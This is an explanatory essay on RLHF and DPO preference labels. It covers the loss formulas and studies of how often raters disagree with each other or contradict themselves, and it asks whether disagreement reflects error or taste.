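# Can human preference labels be wrong in ways that matter for alignment?

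## What is a preference label, and when is one wrong?

A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt a person judged better. Companies that build large language models collect these labels in large numbers. A language model first learns to predict text a fragment at a time, after which it can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to do so helpfully. Developers use preference labels to train that tendency. The labels are a main tool of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a scoring model to the labels, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

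Developers use preference labels because nobody can write a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone, yet most people can point to the better of two attempts. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert calls the labels a "proxy signal" for values that developers cannot specify directly. Many teams now have other AI models do the comparing, and outsiders do not know how much of the preference data used to train the newest models still comes from people. But developers also check those AI judges against human labels, so it still matters whether the human labels are right.

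### From the screen to a stored triple

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described how it collected preference labels in unusual detail in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired crowdworkers as raters, meaning people who compare or score responses. A rater typed a message, saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. Raters could also mark how strong their preference was. The researchers dropped comparisons with the weakest level of preference and treated the rest as "binary and of equal weight".

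Each comparison is stored as a triple, $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, including any conversation so far, $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred (w for winner), and $y_l$ is the other response (l for loser). The triple doesn't record how strongly the rater preferred the winner, or why. As Lambert points out, both responses may be wrong, in which case the label only marks the less bad of the two.

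Two public collections of triples appear throughout research on label quality. HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless") is Anthropic's set of dialogue comparisons. Some raters asked the model for help and picked the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke it and picked the more harmful one. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, call it the most commonly used dataset for alignment and count 112,000 training comparisons and 12,500 test comparisons. TL;DR, which comes from OpenAI, contains 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had raters choose the summary that more faithfully conveyed the post to someone who could not read it.

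### From the triple to a trained model

In RLHF the triples first go into a reward model, a model that gives each response a single score, $r(x,y)$. To get from scores to choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. If one response scores 1 point above the other, the chance that a rater prefers it is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged.

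Training then adjusts the scores to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

$D$ is the dataset of triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. If the reward model scores the winner 1 point higher than the loser, the triple's loss is 0.31. If the label favours the lower-scoring response instead, with the same gap, the loss is 1.31. The Bradley-Terry model allows for some such labels (27% at a gap of 1), but it assumes that their rate depends only on the score gap.

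Next the language model itself learns to produce high-scoring responses, under a restraint:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

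A smaller $\beta$ amplifies differences in reward. The best solution multiplies the old probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. If one response scores 1 point above another, its relative odds increase by a factor of 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. A 73-to-27 preference among raters can therefore become near-certainty in the model's output, which is one reason a small error shared by many labels can grow.

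Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They solved the expression for the best $\pi$ backwards, so that the score becomes $\beta \log \big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's, and the Bradley-Terry loss turns into the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

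$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Each fraction is the probability the model now gives a response divided by the probability the frozen copy gives it. Training raises the winner's fraction relative to the loser's, and it pushes hardest on pairs where the model currently disagrees with the label. This is sensible if the label is right, but a mistaken label on an easy pair produces an equally strong push in the wrong direction.

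### Where the label counts as the right answer

Both losses use the label as the training target. Rafailov and colleagues state the usual assumption that the preferences come from a true reward nobody can observe. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) frames it as a claim about people, that each label is a random draw from what the whole population would choose, and remarks that most researchers rely on this without noticing. A reward model can predict the labels well without being right about anything else. When Bai and colleagues trained on helpfulness data alone, the gaps between the model's scores predicted their raters' choices at very nearly the rates in the formula, which is good evidence that the model had learned what those raters would pick.

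Labels also serve as the answer key when researchers test a reward model. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built *RewardBench*, a widely used benchmark that gives each reward model a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. The model wins if it scores the chosen response higher, so guessing gets 50%. In some sections the choice has a checkable reason, such as a bug in the rejected code. Another section reuses older test sets, including those of HH-RLHF and TL;DR, and they gave it half weight, partly because of noise. They put the known accuracy ceiling on such sets at 60 to 70% and attributed it to disagreement among raters. The top reward model in their table scored 97% on the reasoning section and averaged 74% on the older sets. The sections also differ in difficulty, so label quality cannot explain the whole gap, but a score of 74% is hard to interpret when the labels are doubtful.

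The same goes for judge models, language models that compare or score responses in place of people. Researchers typically validate a judge by how often it matches human labels. *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, does this and calls its human labels "ground truth", but cautions that agreement among the five people who labelled a sample does not guarantee that every label is factually correct.

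Finally, labels decide public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, a website now named Arena, a visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) fits the Bradley-Terry model to these votes, with one score for each language model, whereas a reward model gives each response its own score. Rankings usually scale the scores so that a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains. On that scale, the 73% preference from the worked example is a lead of 174 points. The site had collected over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). No one checks these votes one by one, though money depends on them. Lambert's lecture slides, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, put the annualized revenue of the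 business around the site at roughly 100 million dollars in 2026.

### Wrong by what standard?

A label can conflict with the choice the same rater makes on a second showing, with the choices of other raters, or with an external standard. An external standard is a check on quality that does not depend on the rater's impression, such as a test, a proof or an expert's verification. A label can fail one of these comparisons and pass another, and much of the confusion about "noisy labels" comes from treating them as the same.

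If a rater sees the same pair again a month later and picks the other response, at least one of the two labels does not record a settled preference. Liu and colleagues recommend monitoring raters with repeated pairs, because comparing a rater with an expert penalises honest disagreement as well as carelessness. In their model of carelessness, a rater attends to some comparisons and chooses at random on the rest. If the rater attends to 80% of comparisons, a 73% preference appears in the data as about 68%.

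Repeated labeling also reveals an ambiguity in the Bradley-Terry probability. A probability of 73% could mean that every rater wavers and picks the first response 73% of the time, or that 73% of raters always pick it and the rest never do. One label per pair cannot distinguish raters who have no firm view from raters who firmly disagree with each other.

A rater who changes their answer has not necessarily made a mistake, because people change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes between models that stayed fixed from May 2023 to August 2024. The same voters grew harsher over time, and their share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs of models rose by 1.9 percentage points a month. Yet among votes that did pick a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. This is not a true repeat of one comparison,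 because the prompts differed each time and the study identified voters by network address, which several people can share. Still, it suggests that a choice between two responses keeps its meaning over time better than a judgment of whether either is good enough. Giving the same answer twice doesn't show much either, since a rater who always picks the longer response will be perfectly consistent.

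Most quality checks judge a label by whether other raters agree with it. This standard needs the most care, partly because it depends on who the other raters are. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments" and trained their raters to match those judgments. Bai and colleagues mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. An unusual choice would therefore count as a mistake in the first project but as a data point in the second.

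More importantly, people can want different things. One person asking for medical advice wants a short answer, while another wants the reasoning and the caveats, and neither has misread anything. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish such variation from errors like misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button, and object that preference datasets reduce both to a single label. They cite an analysis of two datasets that attributed fewer than a quarter of the disagreements to pure error, but concede that telling the two apart is still hard in practice.

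The best attempts at telling labelling errors from genuine disagreement come from a neighbouring task, in which people label whether one sentence follows from another. *VariErr NLI* (2024) has people explain their labels and then assess the explanations, including their own, so that a label can count as an error if the person who gave it no longer defends it. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) looks at the four people who labelled that dataset. They agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.31 to 0.41 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and they used the available labels in different proportions. We would expect this pattern from lasting habits of judgment, not from stray clicks. This doesn't establish that the same holds for preferences between chatbot replies, but it would be odd if people differed less there.

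Of these checks, only an external standard can show that all the raters are wrong. Bai and colleagues told raters that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. They found that raters often preferred replies with web links that did not work, an error the raters could have caught by clicking the links. The researchers also wrote a test pair about how American presidential elections work. One reply admits ignorance, while the other fluently and wrongly says that there are 270 electors in total (there are 538) and that a candidate needs 250 votes to win (it takes 270). Their reward models strongly preferred the wrong reply. No rater made that choice, so it is evidence about what the reward models learned from the labels, though the researchers thought the pair was unlike anything in the training data. External standards are not available for every judgment. A test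 can show that code works or that a date is right, but not which of two condolence notes is kinder.

### A slip, a habit and a taste

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a dog can eat grapes. Response A is "Better not. Grapes can damage a dog's kidneys, though I can't tell you how many it takes." Response B is "Yes! Grapes are a healthy treat, and dogs of any size digest them well." A rater chooses B, even though A is right and B is dangerous.

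The rater may have known about grapes, meant to choose A and hit the wrong button. This is a random error, because it does not depend on any feature of the responses that a model could learn. The same rater is just as likely to hit the wrong button when the confident reply is true. Or the rater may have known nothing about dogs and chosen B because it sounded confident. This is a systematic error, because it will recur whenever a confident falsehood is paired with a hesitant truth. The stored triple is the same in both cases, with B as $y_w$ and A as $y_l$.

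Showing the rater the same comparison again, though, will probably correct the slip but not the habit. Adding five more raters would also correct the slip, but if they too know nothing about dogs and trust a confident tone, all six will choose the same wrong answer, and it would take a vet to correct it. High agreement among raters is therefore decent evidence against random error but weak evidence against systematic error.

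If B instead says "No. Grapes can damage a dog's kidneys," both replies are sound, and a rater who prefers the blunt one is expressing a taste for bluntness rather than making an error. But this rater and the one who believed the confident falsehood both push a reward model to give higher scores to replies that sound sure. To tell the two raters apart, someone has to find the pairs where the confident reply is false and check which reply the raters chose.

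## How often do two raters choose different responses?

When two people compare the same pair of chatbot responses, they pick different ones about three or four times in ten. The rate depends on the task, the raters and whether they can call a tie.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts with at least a master's degree compared pairs of long research reports that AI systems had written in answer to the same question. Three experts read each of the 5,651 pairs, and each had to choose the better report. Two experts who read the same pair chose the same report 71.4% of the time.

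The 71.4% figure comes from careful experts making close calls. Before starting, each expert had to match at least 80% of 20 practice labels that the researchers had agreed on after long discussion. In the guidelines, the researchers warned against rewarding length, headings or the sheer number of citations, and they ranked the criteria in case these conflicted, with relevance to the question first. But the researchers had kept only the two best reports for each question, so the experts rarely had the easier task of comparing a good report with an obviously bad one.

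Six years earlier, Stiennon and colleagues had measured almost the same rate, 72%, among the raters they trained to compare TL;DR summaries. Other studies report lower figures. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students label 720 comparisons from HH-RLHF, with two students per comparison, and found 59% agreement. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in chatbots, reports mean agreement of 57.6% across three raters. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, and Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, instead measured how often one rater matched the majority of three others.

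| Study | Date | Task | Who is compared | Ties | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | 2026 | Research reports, 5,651 pairs | Two experts | Not allowed | 71.4% |
| *AttuneBench* | 2026 | Replies in emotional conversations | Two raters, from a group of three | Scored as a two-way choice | 49.1% to 62.6% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 2025 | HH-RLHF dialogues, 720 pairs | Two students | Allowed | 59% |
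| Lyu and colleagues | 2024 | Eleven kinds of instruction, 1,752 pairs | One rater and the majority of three others | Allowed | 67.0% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 2023 | General instructions, 500 pairs | One rater and the majority of three others | Allowed, with half credit if only one side calls a tie | 62.7% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | TL;DR summaries | Two trained raters | Dropped | 72% |

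Ties make the rows hard to compare. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study could answer that neither response was better, and they did so 20% of the time. Both students gave the same answer in 59% of comparisons, and only one had a preference in another 22%. In the remaining 19%, they chose opposite responses. If the undecided students had picked a response at random, agreement would have been at most 70%, close to the rate among the experts.

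How often raters call a tie also varies widely. Raters in *HREF* called a tie in 4.9% of judgments. In *Aya Model* (2024), which compared two versions of one multilingual model, raters judged the responses equally good or bad in 36% of comparisons on average, and in up to 59% for Hindi.

Agreement also falls as the responses become more alike. When researchers on the TL;DR project did the raters' job themselves, they agreed with one another on about 80% of the easiest comparisons, between a human-written summary and a model's, but on only about 65% of the hardest, between two summaries from the same RLHF-trained model. The rate rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) urges caution about the 95% figure. Two people who have discussed a comparison no longer judge it independently, since one may have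 pointed out a fact that the other missed, or may simply have argued better.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who toss coins agree half the time, so 71.4% is less impressive than it sounds. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

Here $a$ is the agreement rate and $c$ is the rate that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each answer. If both raters pick the first response half the time, they both pick the first with probability 1/4 and both pick the second with probability 1/4. So $c = 1/2$, and

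$$\kappa = \frac{a - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\tfrac{1}{2}} = 2a - 1$$

An agreement rate of 71.4% gives a kappa of 0.428, exactly the value that Lv and colleagues report using Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters. The shortcut works because they shuffled the order of the two reports, so raters should not favor either position much more than half the time. It also works roughly for *AttuneBench*, where the two raters furthest apart agreed 49.1% of the time and had a kappa of -0.02, about what they would get by choosing at random.

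Kappa can mislead when one answer dominates. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how assistants use remembered preferences, had two people check 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, yet kappa is 0, because someone who accepted every pair without reading it would have agreed with the second checker just as often. A kappa near zero can mean that people guessed or that they had almost nothing to disagree about, so a reader also needs the agreement rate.

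A kappa of 0.428 counts as "moderate" agreement under a 1977 convention, but we can't tell from that term how many labels are wrong.

### From agreement to error

Suppose every pair has a better response, and every rater picks the worse one with the same probability $e$, independently of the other raters. Two raters then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

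For $a = 0.714$ this gives an error rate of about 17%, or roughly one label in six.

But the same agreement rate could arise in a very different way. Suppose one response is plainly better in 43% of pairs, and every rater picks it. In the other 57%, raters can't tell which response is better and choose at random. They agree on all of the clear pairs and half of the others, which again comes to 71.4%. If the responses in the other pairs are equally good, no label is wrong. If one is better but nobody can tell which, half of those labels are wrong, or 29% of the total. The agreement rate would also be the same if people had firm preferences on those pairs but were evenly split.

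The third expert on each pair doesn't help to decide between these worlds. With three labels and no ties, the experts are either unanimous or split 2 to 1. In a split, only one of the three possible pairings of experts agrees. If $u$ is the share of unanimous pairs, then

$$a = u + \frac{1-u}{3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = \frac{3a-1}{2}$$

The unanimity rate can be calculated from the agreement rate, so it adds no information. It should be 57.1% in each of these worlds. Lv and colleagues report 57.8%, perhaps because some pairs went to a fourth expert.

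Four labels on every pair would help distinguish independent errors from coin tosses. About 12% of pairs would split 2 to 2 with independent errors, compared with about 21% with coin tosses.

Majority votes offer another way to test whether raters are guessing when they disagree. If their errors are independent, two raters can outvote a third who makes a mistake, so the majority of three should match an outside judge more often than a single rater does. If they choose at random on contested comparisons, the majority's choice is random too, and agreement with the judge should not improve. Stiennon and colleagues tried this on the part of their data with enough shared comparisons. A single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three agreed with them 77% of the time. We would expect 78% if errors were independent and 72% if raters chose at random on contested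 summaries. So these raters were not merely guessing on those summaries. Most of them leaned the same way as the researchers, though we cannot tell from this whether the minority made mistakes or just had a less common taste.

The 67.0% agreement in *HREF* is between one rater and the majority of three others. By the same reasoning, and ignoring the few ties, two individual raters in that study would have agreed on about 62% of pairs if their errors were independent, and on 67% if they chose at random on the hard pairs.

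### Errors that raters share

All these estimates are unreliable if raters make the same mistakes, as the six who trusted the confident reply about grapes did. Suppose a falsehood like that fools every rater on 10% of pairs, and raters err independently on the rest. An agreement rate of 71.4% would then imply a total error rate of about 28%, not 17%. The formula gives the lower figure because shared mistakes raise the agreement rate just as shared correct answers do.

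Researchers can also raise agreement in ways that make labels less useful. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell how a UCLA team set out to label television shows consistently by how violent they were. The team got consistent labels, but its scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime action series. The ranked criteria for research reports pose a similar but smaller risk. If every expert puts relevance above coherence because the guidelines require it, their choices will agree more, whether or not readers would rank the two that way.

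If each pair has a better response, then whenever two raters disagree, one of them is wrong. The experts disagreed 28.6% of the time, so at least 14% of their labels must be wrong, whether or not their errors are independent. The share could be lower only if some pairs have no better response, or if the better response differs from person to person.

### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diverging Preferences* that this is the usual case. They studied two datasets with several labels per pair. In MultiPref, four raters compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the scores for about 12,000 pairs. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement, so the researchers used the individual labels instead.

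They counted a pair as contested if raters disagreed about which response was better, and set aside pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This version of kappa gives partial credit when ratings are close but not identical, so the shortcut above does not convert these values into agreement rates.

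The researchers then read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers tested the list on 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.59 on the first dataset and 0.58 on the second. A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
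|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
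| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Made-up facts and other faults in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater mistakes, with over 75% influenced by things like length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. It is easy to see why raters disagreed in their examples. One person asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and got 356 words from one model and 53 from the other. Another told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described the server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

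This goes further than their evidence supports. They inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the responses, which can't show whether a rater hit the wrong button. If the two responses differ in length, as most pairs do, that mistake can be counted as a disagreement about length. Even a real disagreement about length may not be about taste, because one rater may want a short answer while the other assumes without checking that the longer one is better informed.

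The bottom row covers faults in the responses that some raters noticed and others missed, or that raters weighed differently, so it isn't a count of labelling mistakes. A rater who missed a made-up fact did make a mistake, but one who saw it and cared more about the rest of the answer may not have. Still, contested pairs usually contain something that reasonable people could disagree about, which is evidence against blaming disagreement on carelessness alone.

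### The pair, the rater or the question

If disagreement comes from the pairs themselves, raters should disagree on the same pairs however they are asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this by having the same students judge the same responses in two formats. In one, the students saw both responses side by side and chose one. In the other, they scored each response alone from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each student's scores to see which response was rated higher.

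The amount of disagreement barely changed between the two formats. Agreement was 59% side by side and 54% from separate scores, with kappas of 0.40 and 0.38, so they found no support for the common belief that comparisons give cleaner data than scores. But the students disagreed about different responses in each format, and the size of the disagreement in one had a correlation of only 0.2 with its size in the other. They conclude that very few examples are ambiguous for everyone, and that disagreement depends largely on the format and the choice of raters.

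The evidence on format is weaker than it looks, because two raters are too few to show reliably whether a pair is contested. In the earlier example, raters toss coins on 57% of pairs and always agree on the rest, so the chance of disagreement depends only on the pair. Yet if we collected two fresh labels per pair on two occasions, disagreement on the first occasion would have a correlation of only about 0.3 with disagreement on the second, because coin tossers agree by accident half the time. The comparison is rough, since Dsouza and Kovatchev measured the size of each disagreement and used the same students both times. But a correlation of 0.2 does not rule out that many pairs are ambiguous in themselves.

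Their evidence on raters comes from comparing the students with language models of up to 8 billion parameters that labeled the same data. The models agreed with one another far more than the students did, with kappas mostly above 0.8, and had trouble with different examples than the students. This is a reason not to expect small models to produce the same labels as people, but it is little evidence about whether another group of people would have disagreed about the same pairs as the students.

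*AttuneBench* compares people with people, but it has only three raters. The two who agreed least were also the most different demographically. One was a woman aged 18 to 24 with anxiety, and the other was a man aged 25 to 34 with no diagnosis. Three raters are too few to separate the effect of background from that of personality. The three agreed 74.6% of the time on another two-way measure from the same study, so general carelessness doesn't obviously explain why they disagreed about which reply was better.

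### Noise or information?

Some people treat disagreement as noise, so they take a majority vote or have the raters talk until they agree. Others, such as Xu and colleagues, treat it as information and object to reducing a 2-to-1 split to a single label.

Kraus and Kroll think that whether a disagreement reveals a mistake depends on the task. If two people count how often the name Susan appears in a document and get different totals, at least one has miscounted. If they disagree about whether a sentence is sexist, they may be drawing on different experiences and beliefs, and researchers should keep both answers. But Kraus and Kroll also think some answers to subjective questions are less valid than others, because tired raters and unclear instructions produce noise there too.

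Comparing chatbot responses mixes the two kinds of task, and the figures by topic suggest that neither stray slips nor taste explains all the disagreement. In Lv and colleagues' data, kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. Those kappas correspond to agreement rates of about 75% for law and 67% for the arts, so disagreement was only about a quarter lower for law. If stray slips caused all the disagreement, we would expect the same agreement rate for both topics. Taste alone is also an unlikely explanation, because it is hard to see why it would make experts disagree on about 25% of the legal reports.

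In *HREF*, agreement rises similarly, from 62.6% on brainstorming to 74.3% on reasoning over numerical data. The exception is open questions, which had the lowest agreement, 59.5%, even though the example given for that category, whether tomatoes contain MSG, has an answer that can be looked up. On these questions, a rule that always picks the shorter response matched the majority of raters 61.6% of the time, more often than a fellow rater did. Perhaps both responses were usually right and the raters differed over how much explanation they wanted, or perhaps the raters did not know the answers.

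How researchers view disagreement between raters affects the reward model they get. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of combining raters' scores into a single label, using the helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, and trained a reward model to predict those labels. On average, the model scored the two responses 1.57 points apart where raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart where most raters saw a tie. On contested pairs the gap was 1.22. Where some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, it was 1.34, which is closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for ties.

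Outvoting the raters in the minority is a problem if they would make the same choice again, because the reward model then learns to favor one group's preferences over another's. It does little harm if they would choose differently next week.

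## Does the same rater choose the same response twice?

Researchers have to show raters the same pair of responses again to learn whether they would choose differently a week later. Two raters may disagree because their tastes differ, but that cannot explain why one rater chooses response A on Monday and B on Thursday. That rater may have hit the wrong button, noticed something new, changed their mind or never had a view.

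Raters' inconsistency also limits how often they agree with each other. Suppose two raters have identical tastes, and each picks A over B 80% of the time. They will agree with each other only 68% of the time, and each will repeat their own earlier choice at the same rate. So some of the disagreement between raters may come from inconsistency rather than different tastes.

### Ten people, three days later

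*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a retest in which ten of the 87 raters judged the same pairs of answers again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. The answers were to questions the raters had themselves put to ChatGPT. For each question, one model wrote both answers, using notes about the rater for only one of them. Raters compared the two on a five-point scale that ran from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

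| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
| Either | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 77% |

The intervals treat the 75 comparisons as independent, but only ten people made them. One or two erratic raters could have shifted the total a lot, so the real uncertainty is wider. Even if the comparisons were independent, a gap as large as the one between slight and clear preferences would appear by chance about one time in six. The retest is enough to reject the idea that people nearly always repeat their choices on such pairs, but not to determine whether the usual rate is 60% or 75%.

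In the other 24 comparisons, the rater could have either reversed their choice or moved to "about the same", and the published counts do not separate the two. Across the whole study, raters called a tie 18% of the time. If the ten raters did so at that rate on the second occasion, 13 or 14 of the 24 would be ties and only about ten would be reversals. The scale also makes slight preferences look less stable than clear ones, because a rater has to move only one step from "slightly better" to reach "about the same", but two steps from "much better".

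Still, these raters had advantages that most raters don't. They had asked the questions themselves, so they presumably knew what they wanted to find out, and the researchers had picked pairs whose answers differed substantially. Yet on 12 of the 46 clear preferences, their ratings moved at least two steps in three days.

People can be much steadier than this on a five-point scale when asked a different question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people how similar two responses were, rather than which was better. After a substantial delay, the researchers showed some pairs again in reverse order and collected 24 repeat scores each for overall similarity, meaning and form. Raters gave exactly the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 19 for meaning and 18 for form, and none of the 72 repeats moved by more than one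 step. On meaning, two different raters were within one step of each other only 81.5% of the time. These raters differed from one another but stayed close to their own earlier scores, as we would expect if their judgments differed in lasting ways. The preference retest fits this pattern less well, though both samples are tiny.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* therefore drops the slight preferences and trains and tests a reward model on 291 clear ones. It describes the model's 72.8% accuracy as "approaching the test-retest consistency of 73.9%". This treats the retest rate as the highest possible accuracy, but the limit could be higher. Ties aside, if raters are equally consistent on every pair, the conversion used earlier for two raters implies that a label matches the rater's usual choice about 85% of the time, so a model that always predicted the usual choice would score about 85%. The best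 possible score is 73.9% only if raters always make the same choice on some pairs and choose at random on the rest.

### Identical replies, different scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for self-contradiction in data that others had collected. They argue that researchers have put great effort into combining preference labels but very little into asking whether the labels record preferences at all.

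The researchers used two datasets in which raters give scores out of 100 instead of choosing between responses. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful various requests to a chatbot are. Few raters saw the same item twice, so the researchers used an embedding model to find near-repeats. The model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The researchers kept pairs from the same rater with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 is the maximum. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the rater's two scores differed by 15 points or more.

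By this measure, 136 of 683 candidate pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Neither figure cleanly measures how often raters contradict themselves. All but one of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical replies. In the rest, the rater scored two different replies and may have had good reason to prefer one. An appendix reports a far higher PRISM rate at the same threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. That rate is nearly the same for loosely related prompts as for identical ones, so it seems to reflect the ordinary spread of a rater's scores more than self-contradiction.

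The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged three of the pairs equivalent and decided which prompt was more harmful in the other four. For example, the researcher judged a request for a story about children tormenting a cat less harmful than a request for a more graphic version. By the definitions in the appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies are cases where a rater gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score, as the researchers expected. Counting these cases as consistent lowers the rate to about 20%.

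The best evidence is 44 pairs of scores in PRISM where the prompt, the reply and the model were the same. The two scores in a pair differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. Ghafouri and colleagues read each pair and sorted it by the likely cause of the difference.

| Likely cause | Example | Scores | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it | A stock greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
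| Constructed preference: the rater builds a judgment from whatever stands out at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact: the rater misunderstands the task or does not read the reply | A reply that repeats the prompt word for word | 47, 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 | 1 |

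Ghafouri and colleagues chose these cases because the scores differed, so the cases cannot show how often people give identical replies different scores. They classified greetings as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference anyone might have about a greeting. That reasoning mostly explains why all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, ended up as non-attitudes, so this strong link does less than they suggest to show that their categories capture something real.

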